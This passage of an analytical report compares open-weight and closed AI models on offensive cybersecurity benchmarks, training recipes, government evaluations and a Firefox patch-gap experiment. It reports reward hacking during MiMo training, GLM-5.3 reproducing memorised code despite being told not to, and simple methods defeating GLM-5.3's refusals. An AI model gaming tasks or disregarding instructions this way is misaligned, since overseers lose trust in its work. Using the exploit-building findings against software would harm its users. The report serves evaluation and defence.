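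If the allegation is true, part of GLM-5.2's ability came from models trained at other companies' expense. Copying would explain less of GLM-5.3's ability. On CyberGym, GLM-5.2 scored 77.2%, about what one would expect from a good copy of Opus 4.8, which scored 78.1%, but GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%. On Z.ai's Code Bench, GLM-5.2 scored 23.4%, Opus 4.8 scored 29.5% and GLM-5.3 scored 34.5%. Imitating Opus 4.8 is unlikely to have raised GLM-5.3's scores this far above Opus 4.8's, although Z.ai could have trained on only Opus 4.8's best answers or used a newer model as the teacher.

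The security-research site dualuse describes a similar earlier case, in which GLM-5.1, allegedly distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, outperformed that model on ten private penetration-testing scenarios. Either the allegation was wrong or distillation was only part of the training.

### MiMo-V2.6: scores during reinforcement learning

Xiaomi's record can be used to separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the stages before it. *MiMo-V2.6* (LLM-Core Xiaomi, 2026) follows two models, Pro (1.02 trillion parameters) and Flash (310 billion), through one reinforcement learning run each. Both had already been through pre-training, a further stage called mid-training that used many examples of agents at work, and a short round of supervised fine-tuning.

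Xiaomi tested the models on DeepSWE throughout the run, averaging three attempts at each task. Pro rose from 58.4% to 72.6% and Flash from 48.7% to 65.7%, with some fluctuation along the way. Reinforcement learning was the only training between these measurements, so supervised fine-tuning can't explain the rise. Flash finished above Pro's starting score, though Pro is more than three times its size.

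The gains also appeared with harnesses not used in training. In a separate experiment, Xiaomi trained a model with four simple harnesses and tested it with three others, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The model's average DeepSWE score with those three rose from about 50% to 66%.

Even so, reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the improvement over Xiaomi's previous model. That model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, scored 19.0% on DeepSWE. Its successor already scored 58.4% when reinforcement learning began, so about 39 of the 54 points gained came before that stage. The gain in Z.ai's single before-and-after comparison could be split in a similar way.

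Xiaomi also plots a steady rise during reinforcement learning on MiMo Cyber Bench, its in-house test of vulnerability reproduction. The report's text gives exact cyber scores only for the finished models:

| Test | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | MiMo-V2.6-Flash | MiMo-V2.6-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (corrected by Xiaomi) | 40.0% | 95.1% | 94.0% |
| MiMo Cyber Bench | 0.0% | 77.2% | 80.2% |
| SEC Bench Pro (complex flaws) | 17.7% | 47.5% | 66.3% |
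| ExploitBench | 16.6% | 25.3% | 47.9% |
| ExploitGym | 0.2% | 6.0% | 17.8% |

These changes reflect everything that differed between the two generations, including a final round of distillation, in which a single combined model was trained to imitate specialist versions. That round made little difference to the DeepSWE scores, which ended at 71.9% for Pro and 67.9% for Flash, but its effect on the cyber scores is unknown.

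The older model's zero on MiMo Cyber Bench is odd, because that model reproduced 40% of the flaws in CyberGym. Perhaps Xiaomi chose tasks that the older model had failed, or the older model didn't work properly in the new harness. Either way, the 80-point rise is a poor measure of how much skill the new model gained.

Flash, the smaller model, matches Pro on CyberGym and nearly matches it on MiMo Cyber Bench, but scores about half as high on ExploitBench and a third as high on ExploitGym. The cyber tasks that Xiaomi describes using for reinforcement learning all involved reproducing flaws. Flash apparently caught up with Pro on the skill it had practised but carried less of it over to exploitation, where Pro's broader knowledge may have helped.

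### What the training cost

Xiaomi puts the cost of reinforcement learning at $2.6 million for Pro and $0.9 million for Flash. It used GRPO, and each step included 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, about 25,000 in total. Attempts averaged between 110,000 and 150,000 tokens. For Pro, producing the attempts accounted for 43.8% of the cost, updating the weights for 43.5%, and grading for 12.7%.

A timeline in the report covers 30 steps. If that was the whole run, Xiaomi trained on about 750,000 attempts. That is a seventh as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but each of Xiaomi's was a long task that used tools. The cost for Pro comes to about $3.50 per attempt, including the cost of groups that Xiaomi discarded because every attempt had the same result.

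Only 4% of the tasks were in cybersecurity, or about 63 per step, compared with 68% in coding. Their proportional share of the Pro budget would be roughly $100,000, though the true share could differ because the length of attempts varied enormously between types of task. This figure also excludes the cost of building the tasks and of all the earlier training. The reinforcement learning for Flash would have fitted within the budget that Wallace and colleagues assumed for an attacker working with gpt-oss, provided the attacker already had a comparable starting model and suitable tasks.

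### Confirmed bugs as a supply of tasks

Such tasks are plentiful because the software industry has recorded bugs for years. OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service, supplies tens of thousands of manually confirmed flaws. Xiaomi says no other type of security task comes close to that number.

The automatic check on each attempt must be accurate and take little compute. A large program may crash in dozens of ways, so the check must establish that the model triggered the intended flaw, which is harder than detecting a crash. Xiaomi found that CyberGym's comparison of the unrepaired and repaired programs sometimes gives the wrong result. For example, it can reject a correct answer when the repair is incomplete.

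Xiaomi corrected CyberGym before testing its own models, so their scores of 94% and 95% aren't comparable with GLM-5.3's 84.5%. If some of the original tasks were impossible to pass, GLM-5.3 may have been closer to the highest achievable score than 84.5% suggests. Scores also depend on how much information the agent is given. According to noze, one agent's success rate in CyberGym's original tests rose from 3.45% with the least information to 17.12% with the most.

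CyberGym also draws its 1,507 flaws from OSS-Fuzz. The description of the cyber tasks does not mention Xiaomi removing these flaws from its training tasks, so MiMo may have practised on some of the test questions. ExploitGym and ExploitBench require more than a crash, so any overlap would affect their results less.

### Reward hacking and the countermeasures

Most of the reward hacking Xiaomi describes occurred in coding tasks where the model had to fix a bug in an old version of a public program. In one task, it installed a newer release and read the fix there. In others, it copied the latest source code from the internet or looked up the discussion of the original bug. When this happens in training, the model earns a reward for finding an answer instead of working one out.

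Xiaomi first added mid-training examples in which the model recognises such a shortcut and returns to the task. It then removed leftover files and later versions of the code from the environments and blocked network access. A "hack agent" searched for remaining loopholes and found many that Xiaomi hadn't seen in training. The developers closed them and reran the agent, repeating this until it found no more.

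Checks continued during the run because a model can find new shortcuts as it improves. On most coding tasks, a second model compared the attempts in each group and set the reward to zero for any confirmed hack. These checks matter more because Xiaomi's training formula has no KL penalty.

Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the run. That could still mean up to 500 confirmed hacks in a step, and the percentage doesn't include hacks that the grader missed.

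The grader also discouraged behaviour that fell short of outright cheating. Without the grader, the models increasingly passed tests by suppressing errors or relaxing a program's input checks. Relaxed input checks are a common source of security flaws in real software.

### What Xiaomi published, and a missing comparison

Along with its MiMo models, Xiaomi published a training log, its reinforcement learning software, a simple harness, and about 7,000 training tasks with verifiers. About 1,000 of these involve reproducing vulnerabilities. Xiaomi also released a 9-billion-parameter model, made by training Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B on outputs from MiMo. Someone who wants to train a small security model therefore no longer has to build the tasks or find a suitable starting model.

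Xiaomi used this package to train separate copies of the small model for coding, cybersecurity, general work and web design. Its scores show the effect of distillation and reinforcement learning separately:

| Test | Original Qwen3.5-9B | After distillation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo Cyber Bench (mini) | 5.7% | 31.3% | 47.0% |
| MiMo Code Bench (mini) | 19.5% | 51.6% | 59.9% |
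| SWE-bench Verified | 60.0% | 61.1% | 66.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 27.0% | 37.1% | 52.8% |

On the cyber test, distillation added about 26 points and reinforcement learning about 16. Both in-house tests use the same types of task as the training did, so they are weak evidence of how well the skills transfer. On the two public tests in the table, where the questions come from elsewhere, reinforcement learning added more than distillation did.

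To find out which part of a training programme causes a gain, researchers usually run an ablation, which repeats the training with that part removed. Xiaomi ran ablations on the grader and on a technique for keeping the training stable, but reports none that removed the cyber tasks. Z.ai reports no ablation of its security data either, so GLM-5.3's gains can be attributed only to post-training as a whole. The rise in Xiaomi's curves can be attributed to reinforcement learning specifically, but the effect of the security tasks (4% of the total) can't be separated from that of the coding tasks (68%).

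This matters for any developer who wants a model that is good at programming but poor at attacking software. If the security tasks produced most of the cyber gains, leaving them out of training would help. If ordinary programming practice produced most of them, the developer would have to accept that improving the model's programming also improves its ability to attack, or rely on other safeguards.

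Xiaomi could help answer this question with models it has already trained. It reports the cyber score of the small model trained on cyber tasks, but not that of the copy trained only on coding. If the coding copy also scored well above 31.3%, training on coding alone would have improved its ability to reproduce flaws. Because Xiaomi published the starting model, the tasks and the training software, other researchers can make the same comparison and could also test exploitation.

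## Independent tests of open-weight models against closed ones

Z.ai and Xiaomi tested their own models and chose the harnesses and settings. Outside testers can run open-weight and closed models under the same conditions, and several have used the results to estimate how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Their estimates for 2026 range from about four to seven months. This gap matters most to defenders who can use the strongest closed models, because it is how long they have to find and fix flaws before anyone can download a model of similar ability.

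### Turning scores into months

To measure the gap between an open-weight model and closed ones, a tester gives them the same tasks, finds the earliest closed model that scored about as well as the open-weight model, and compares their release dates. For example, if GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scores about the same as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and no earlier closed model did as well, the gap is four months.

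The choice of dates can change the measured gap between open-weight and closed models by weeks. Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5.3's weights two weeks after announcing the model in August. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April but gave access only to selected defenders. The gap is also shortest on the day an open-weight model appears, and it grows by a month every month until a better open-weight model replaces it.

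A gap in months is a poor measure of the difference in ability, because progress can come in jumps. In tests by the US government's CAISI, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, even though Mythos Preview was two months older. GLM-5.2 could still be only four months behind, because the best closed models had improved so much between February and April.

Testers who use several benchmarks also need a way to combine them. CAISI uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring human exams. It assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

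p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together from all the results, so it can compare models given different tests. It sets the scale so that a 400-point gap equals a tenfold difference in the odds of success. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points below it would solve the task about 9% of the time.

The formula simplifies considerably by giving each model a single level of ability. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored similarly on ExploitBench, at 40.7% and 38.1%, but GPT-5.5 led by 70.5% to 48.4% on CTF-Archive, a set of difficult capture-the-flag challenges. An open-weight model could therefore match a closed one on the combined scale and still be months behind at one kind of attack.

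### The UK study of short tasks and a long attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of the gap between open-weight and closed models in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which AISI picked because each was a candidate for the strongest open-weight model when it was released.

AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography, attacks on websites and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Of these, 18 need only a technical background, 25 need one to three years of security experience, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each.

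GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. GLM-5.2 matched the closed models at all four difficulty levels, although eight expert tasks are too few to support strong conclusions about the hardest work. AISI also repeated the comparison with all 96 tasks in its collection and a limit of 50 million tokens. Each open-weight model still matched the same closed models, so the tighter token limit in the first comparison doesn't explain the result.

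The second test was a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished level with Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older than GLM-5.2.

AISI's overall estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap comes from these comparisons, but DeepSeek V4-Pro must be more than seven months behind the best closed models on long attacks. On the range, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models for cyber work even when it came out.

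AISI treats the range as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has far fewer ranges than tasks. AISI also can't tell why a model stalls. GLM-5.2 may have lacked the skill to carry out step 12, or it may have failed to keep following its plan after using tens of millions of tokens. An attacker with a better harness could fix the second problem much more easily than the first.

AISI had found a gap of six to ten months in its internal tests of open-weight models released from January to September 2025. The new estimate is shorter, but the two ranges overlap and each depends on a few models, so the evidence that the gap is closing is only moderate. AISI also warned that the result does not show how soon open-weight models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.2 had caught up with closed models from before that jump.

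The open-weight models were much cheaper to run at their developers' advertised prices:

| Model | One range run of 100 million tokens | Average cost per task, on tasks both models in the pair always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

One run with Opus 4.5 costs as much as about 71 runs with V4-Pro. The extra runs would help an attacker who can practise on a private copy of the target. AISI gave every model the same number of attempts, so its comparison doesn't reflect this advantage. The real costs may differ from those in the table because AISI ran the open-weight models through other suppliers.

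### American tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI also assessed GLM-5.2 in July and rated its cyber ability level with that of Opus 4.6, as AISI had on its short tasks. CAISI rated the model's overall ability level with that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so GLM-5.2 was closer to the leading models in cyber ability than in overall ability.

CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers with Z.ai's recommended settings. To check the setup, it reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores in science and mathematics. For the closed models, it had the developers' outer filters switched off to measure the models' capabilities rather than what customers could access.

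One result suggests that public benchmarks may overstate GLM-5.2's ability. CAISI keeps a private test, PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another language. GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on PortBench but matched it on the cyber tests, and both main cyber tests are public. Familiarity with public tasks could explain the difference, but so could a weakness in large programming projects, which PortBench measures and the cyber tests mostly don't.

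CAISI also tested whether GLM-5.2 would refuse requests. The model refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused to develop the exploit in ten ExploitBench tasks. Its training had evidently made it respond more to openly harmful wording than to the nature of the work.

AISI and CAISI then jointly tested Kimi K3, shortly after Moonshot announced it in July. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 did not manage to run code of its own choosing, the benchmark's top level, on any of the 41 flaws, whereas the most capable closed models did so on 20 on average.

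Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs and stopped at about step 15 on average in the other nine. Four publicly released closed models had already completed the range, the best of them in six and seven runs out of ten.

With one success in ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, but that success shows that a downloadable model can carry out the full attack. AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help once someone has given it a foothold and a target.

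### GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview

GLM-5.3 soon provided evidence of how long open-weight models would take to reproduce the jump of April 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by Anthropic, which had built Mythos Preview, and concludes that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete exploits on its own.

*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410 (14%). These rates are too close to show which model is better. The similar results put GLM-5.3 four to five months behind, counting from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the release of GLM-5.3.

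The rates look low compared with earlier results on the same benchmark. Lee and Brumley found that Mythos Preview fully exploited 18 of the 41 flaws, or 44%. The two figures may be compatible, because 410 attempts would be ten per flaw, and 56 successes could be about three in ten attempts on each of 18 flaws. But the low rate could also mean that Anthropic's setup limited Mythos Preview's performance, in which case the near tie would understate its lead.

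Anthropic also has an internal benchmark of exploits against compiled programs, in which the model must take control of the instructions a program executes. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of 100 randomly chosen tasks. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded on none. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* gives 6% for Mythos Preview and 0% for both Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The order of the models is uncertain because there were so few successes. A model that succeeds 2% of the time would score zero on 100 tasks about one time in eight.

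Other trials paired the model with security researchers. In one session, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files from a visitor's computer. Researchers also used it to find exploitable flaws in wireless drivers, graphics drivers and the software of network devices. In a further trial, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash received public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, and combined them into a working exploit chain. Kumari reports that this cost $20.40 and took eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of a person's attention.

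These trials are closer to real attacks than benchmarks are, and they include combining separate flaws, which ExploitBench and ExploitGym leave out. They are also harder to interpret. The people involved were professionals who could recognise a promising lead, so the results don't show what a beginner could achieve. A few successful sessions also don't show how often the same effort would fail.

Fasano and colleagues found that simple methods of getting around GLM-5.3's refusals worked 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, but did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. When Anthropic altered GLM-5.3's weights to weaken the refusals, the model refused only 6% of harmful requests, as Tom's Hardware reports, and it could still do most of its normal work.

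### Anthropic's interest and the outside evidence

Anthropic has a commercial stake in these results because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic was considering a stock-market listing and asking for AI regulation when it published the results. Evidence that a free rival is dangerous supports the case for restricting such models. But Anthropic also had a reason not to publish the results, because calling a free rival nearly as good as Mythos Preview is poor advertising.

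The choice of comparison also makes GLM-5.3 look closer to the leading model than it was. By September, Anthropic had a stronger model, Mythos 5. It scored almost 24 points higher than GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, according to Z.ai's own figures, which Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters as unverified.

CAISI largely agrees with Anthropic about the model's ability. In an assessment published on 17 September, twelve days before Anthropic's, it called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work so far. It estimated that the model was about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Counting back four months from August gives April, when Mythos Preview appeared. CAISI sells no models, but it is part of the US government, which is a rival of China.

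Japan's AI Safety Institute provides further support from outside both companies and the United States. On 2 October it had reported that advanced exploit-writing had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent, based on a test of GLM-5.2. It then repeated the test with GLM-5.3 and published the new result on 30 October, which 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) describes in detail. The test was ExploitBench, normally with one attempt at each of the 41 flaws:

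| Model | Average capabilities reached, out of 16 | Flaws with at least primitives inside the sandbox | Flaws where the model took control of execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 31 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 19 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 5 | 0 |

In seven of the eight cases in the last column, GLM-5.3 ran code of its own choosing. Those seven cases are 17% of the flaws, and the difference from Anthropic's 12% of attempts could be due to chance. A government tester that doesn't sell models therefore got a result similar to Anthropic's.

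### How the harness nearly hid GLM-5.3's ability

The Japanese institute's first run had suggested the opposite, with GLM-5.3 averaging 0.61 out of 16 compared with 2.80 for its predecessor. According to the logs, the model had never submitted anything to the grader on 32 of the 41 flaws.

The institute then changed three settings in the harness so that it explicitly turned reasoning on, kept the model's reasoning in its record of the task, and sent earlier reasoning back with each new request. Submissions rose from 19 to 181, and the average score rose almost fourteenfold to 8.34. GLM-5.2 gained much less from the same changes, rising from 2.80 to 3.37. Because the institute changed all three settings together, it couldn't tell which one mattered.

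Reinforcement learning plausibly explains the collapse. GLM-5.3 learned to handle long tasks by building on its own reasoning, so a harness that discards that reasoning after each step puts the model in conditions it never trained for. A tester who stopped after the first run would have reported that the new model was harmless.

The table compares results for the two GLM models on ExploitBench, as a percentage of the available capabilities:

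| Tester | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| CAISI | 21.4% | about 61% |
| AISI and CAISI together | 24% | not tested |
| Japan's institute, original settings | 17.5% | 3.8% |
| Japan's institute, revised settings | 21.0% | 52.1% |

Apart from the failed run, the testers' results broadly agree. CAISI's figure for GLM-5.3 is the highest partly because CAISI gave the model three attempts at each flaw and kept the best result. The agreement supports Z.ai's own score, for which the company's claim had been the only evidence.

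The comparison with Opus 4.8 in the Japanese test is less certain, because the institute reran only the two GLM models with the revised settings. CAISI measured Opus 4.8 at 38.1%, compared with 32.6% in the Japanese test. Both figures are well below GLM-5.3's, so GLM-5.3 probably leads Opus 4.8 at this task.

### Longer attacks and remembered code

The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on whole attacks instead of single exploits. Its benchmark, CyScenarioBench, uses scenarios based on real incidents, in which the model has to choose a route, carry out steps that depend on each other and recover from dead ends. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once and refused none. In those three, it moved from a compromised application to internal services and coordinated work across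 several machines.

This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but closed models have done far better. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios, according to The Straits Times, and Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* mentions another closed-model result of 12 out of 12. Irregular used different scenarios in these tests, so the results aren't directly comparable, but that alone probably doesn't explain a gap as large as 3 of 13 versus 9 of 10.

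Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3. Eight months is only a rough estimate of the gap, because Irregular did not claim that the two models scored the same. It fits AISI's finding that open-weight models are further behind closed models on long attacks than on short tasks.

In another test, Irregular hid new flaws in copies of open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model made some use of code it had reconstructed from memory. A model that remembers the original program can compare it with the altered copy and notice the difference. This method can't find an unknown flaw in current software, because there is no version without the flaw to compare it with.

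In a separate set of tests, Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce remembered code. The model still repeatedly wrote such code out word for word and used it to reach the right answer. Irregular calls this reward hacking.

Closed models also rely on remembered code, so this doesn't necessarily favour GLM-5.3. But when testers use public flaws, memory may make the gap look shorter than it is, because an open-weight model released months after the closed model it matches may have trained on more recent text, including published analyses of those flaws. The Japanese institute notes that it can't tell from its result which solutions were remembered and which were new. A remembered solution is about as useful as a new one to an attacker who wants to exploit known flaws on unpatched machines.

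### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a longer gap for GLM-5.3 than CAISI found. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines cyber benchmarks into one index. In October it announced that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August gives January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview existed.

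| Tester | Open-weight model | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 32-step cyber range | almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several benchmarks combined | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | CAISI's September assessment | about 4 months |
| Anthropic | GLM-5.3 | ExploitBench | 4 to 5 months |
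| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | About fifteen benchmarks combined | 6 to 7 months |

The mix of tasks probably explains much of the difference. Epoch AI assessed Mythos Preview with an index of about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model builds exploits. A model that matches Mythos Preview on one of them can still trail it on the others. For finding flaws, though, the gap may be almost nothing. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that GLM-5.2 did roughly as well as Claude Mythos at detecting certain vulnerabilities in a test by Semgrep, which sells security products. That test covered only detection, so it doesn't contradict CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 was far behind at building exploits.

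Testers disagree on whether open-weight models are closest to closed ones in security. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the leading models in cyber work than overall. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in general ability since January 2026, shorter than the gap it found in cyber. The two organisations use different benchmarks and models, so the disagreement may be due more to the tests than to the models' abilities.

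Token limits affect models unequally. In the Japanese test, GLM-5.3 used about 11.3 million tokens on average before it first reached the faulty code, more than either of the other two models. But reaching it cost $3.70 with GLM-5.3, compared with $7.26 with Opus 4.8. A token limit would therefore put GLM-5.3 at a disadvantage, while a spending limit would favour it. Attackers care about spending, so a test with equal token limits may make an open-weight model look less useful to them than it is.

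Most testers also put limited effort into elicitation, finding the prompts, settings and tools that bring out a model's full ability. AISI says it made no special effort to do this and probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly. The Japanese test shows that the error can be much larger. The error is usually an underestimate, because a bad setup can hide an ability but can't create a working exploit. After an open-weight model is released, better harnesses may therefore narrow its measured gap with closed models.

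CAISI and AISI tested closed models with their outer filters off, but ordinary customers get them with the filters on. In ExploitGym, such filters stopped most of GPT-5.5's attempts at the start. An attacker with no special access therefore has to choose between an unfiltered GLM-5.3 and a filtered closed model, and the open-weight model may already be better for writing exploits.

MiMo-V2.6 is harder to rank because no outside tester has run it alongside the others. Xiaomi's own ExploitBench score would put the Pro model between Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, but Xiaomi chose the settings, and the Japanese test shows how much settings can change a score.

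### A network without defenders

The Last Ones begins with the intruder already inside the network. The testers built a complete route to the goal, so a solution is guaranteed to exist. No security team watches for intruders, no defensive software blocks suspicious programs, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI and CAISI state all of these limits themselves.

Detection alone could lower success rates a great deal. If each of the 32 steps carried a 5% chance that someone would notice the intruder and shut the attack down, a model that could otherwise finish every time would succeed in 19% of attacks. With a 2% chance per step, it would succeed in 52%. Kimi K3's success rate of one run in ten would fall to about one in fifty at 5% per step, or one in twenty at 2%.

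The calculation treats a step as a single action, but a model may issue dozens of commands to complete one. A model that needs fewer commands would have a larger advantage in a defended network, so the real gap between open and closed models could be wider than the range results suggest. It could also be narrower if modern defences stop both kinds of model at the same early step. Testing this would require ranges with active defenders and a penalty for every alarm.

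A test range without defenders is a reasonable approximation of the many small organisations that have no one watching their networks at night. An attacker with a cheap model can try a large number of these organisations and abandon any that resist. But the range still gives the model an initial foothold, which a real attacker would have to gain.

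## Evidence from real software and real incidents

Unlike a cyber range, the current version of a popular program may offer no route to the goal, because its developers keep finding and fixing the flaws an attacker would use. Epoch AI set GLM-5.3 this harder task in autumn 2026, with Firefox as the target. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model built a working attack on all six versions tested.

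### Firefox and the patch gap

Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so fixes appear online before users receive the update that contains them. Security researchers call this interval the patch gap. Anyone who reads a fix can try to work out which flaw it repairs. Unlike most attacks on N-days, an attack in the patch gap also works against people who have installed every available update.

The six versions came out between 17 September and 26 October. For each one, GLM-5.3 could use only what was public on the day of release, including fixes that the version didn't yet contain. It had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and attacking each version cost about $1,000 in compute.

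Once an attempt had begun, the model worked alone. It chose which repairs to study, diagnosed its own crashes and abandoned approaches that weren't working. But Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment, and the six attacks account for only about 6% of that. A criminal group could skip some of the other spending because it has no reason to keep later information from the model, but it would still need a harness and suitable instructions. The $1,000 is best read as the cost of one more attack for a group that already has a working set-up.

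The six successes out of six are also less general than they sound, because all of them relied on the same gap in Firefox's defences and so weren't independent. The published repairs alone did not get the model past those defences, so it also needed a second flaw that nobody had published. According to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), the model found this flaw afresh each time. Ament and colleagues reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October, three days before they published their results. Repeating the experiment on later versions would show whether GLM-5.3 can find another flaw to replace this one.

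Mozilla now ships an update every week. If an attack takes 12 to 48 hours to build, an attacker who started on release day and needed the full 48 hours would have about five days in which it worked on fully updated browsers, and longer on browsers that had not been updated. If Mozilla shipped each fix within a day of publishing it, the attack would have almost no time to work. Ament and colleagues also suggest that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship.

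Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that an attacker would still have to bring people to the web page before the flaw was fixed. The attacker would then have to profit from what the page collected. Saved passwords and the cookies that keep someone logged in can be valuable, but the experiment didn't test whether an attacker could use them.

In Epoch AI's test, similar attacks on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of compute. The GLM-5.3 models exploited Chrome flaws in the Japanese institute's test and in the Anthropic trials that Kumari describes, but people had chosen those flaws. Epoch AI let the model choose and required it to get through the whole browser, which may explain the difference.

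Closed models could exploit the patch gap earlier. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches. From 21 patches to the Windows kernel, it built eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, even though the Windows source code is not public. GLM-5.3's perfect record on Firefox can't be compared directly with Mythos Preview's result, because Anthropic counted individual patches, while Epoch AI let the model pick the most promising patch in each release. But anyone can download GLM-5.3, whereas few people had access to Mythos Preview.

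### Defensive use of open-weight models

Epoch AI's experiment gave Mozilla a flaw to fix. Z.ai claims defensive results on a much larger scale, and its ledger lists 2,436 vulnerabilities reported in 269 software projects. This total is a poor measure of how much safer the software has become, because a report helps users only after a maintainer confirms the flaw and ships a fix.

The number of automated findings can fall sharply when someone checks them. In October, OpenAI ran a system built on an unreleased closed model against the Linux kernel. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the system flagged 2,300 possible flaws, reproduced 1,700 of them and built working privilege-escalation exploits for 948, at about $1,279 each. During the ten-day scan, other contributors fixed more than 100 kernel flaws of the same type.

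Few projects have as many contributors as Linux. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors to maintain a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*. The foundation had known for two years about the weakness behind October's most serious disclosure. The team didn't consider it urgent and couldn't agree on a fix that wouldn't break third-party extensions. More reports from AI models would not have solved that problem, though a working exploit might have changed the team's priorities.

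Defenders also use open-weight models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate July's break-in after safeguards on closed models got in the way. CBS News names Claude Opus and Fable among those models. An investigator who wants to know what hostile code does has to ask much the same questions as an attacker who wants to use it, so a filter that checks only the request will block some of both. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives vetted defenders fuller access to closed models, which could remove this obstacle, but a company in the middle of a breach may not have time to apply. An open-weight model also lets the company keep the evidence on its own machines.

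### Documented misuse

Most published cases of criminal use involve closed models, according to *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a paper from the British defence and security think tank RUSI. The paper summarises the main reports of 2026. In May, Google described criminals preparing to attack many targets with a zero-day exploit, and was highly confident that they had developed it with help from AI. In June, Anthropic documented growing use of models to write malware, steal passwords and extract data. In July, OpenAI reported disrupting a Cambodian network that used ChatGPT for investment and romance scams and to impersonate police.

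Some of these activities depend on exploit-writing skill far more than others. Only Google's case involved a new exploit. A scam network needs fluent messages in many languages, which much weaker models can write. Widespread AI-assisted fraud therefore does not show that criminals have the abilities ExploitBench measures.

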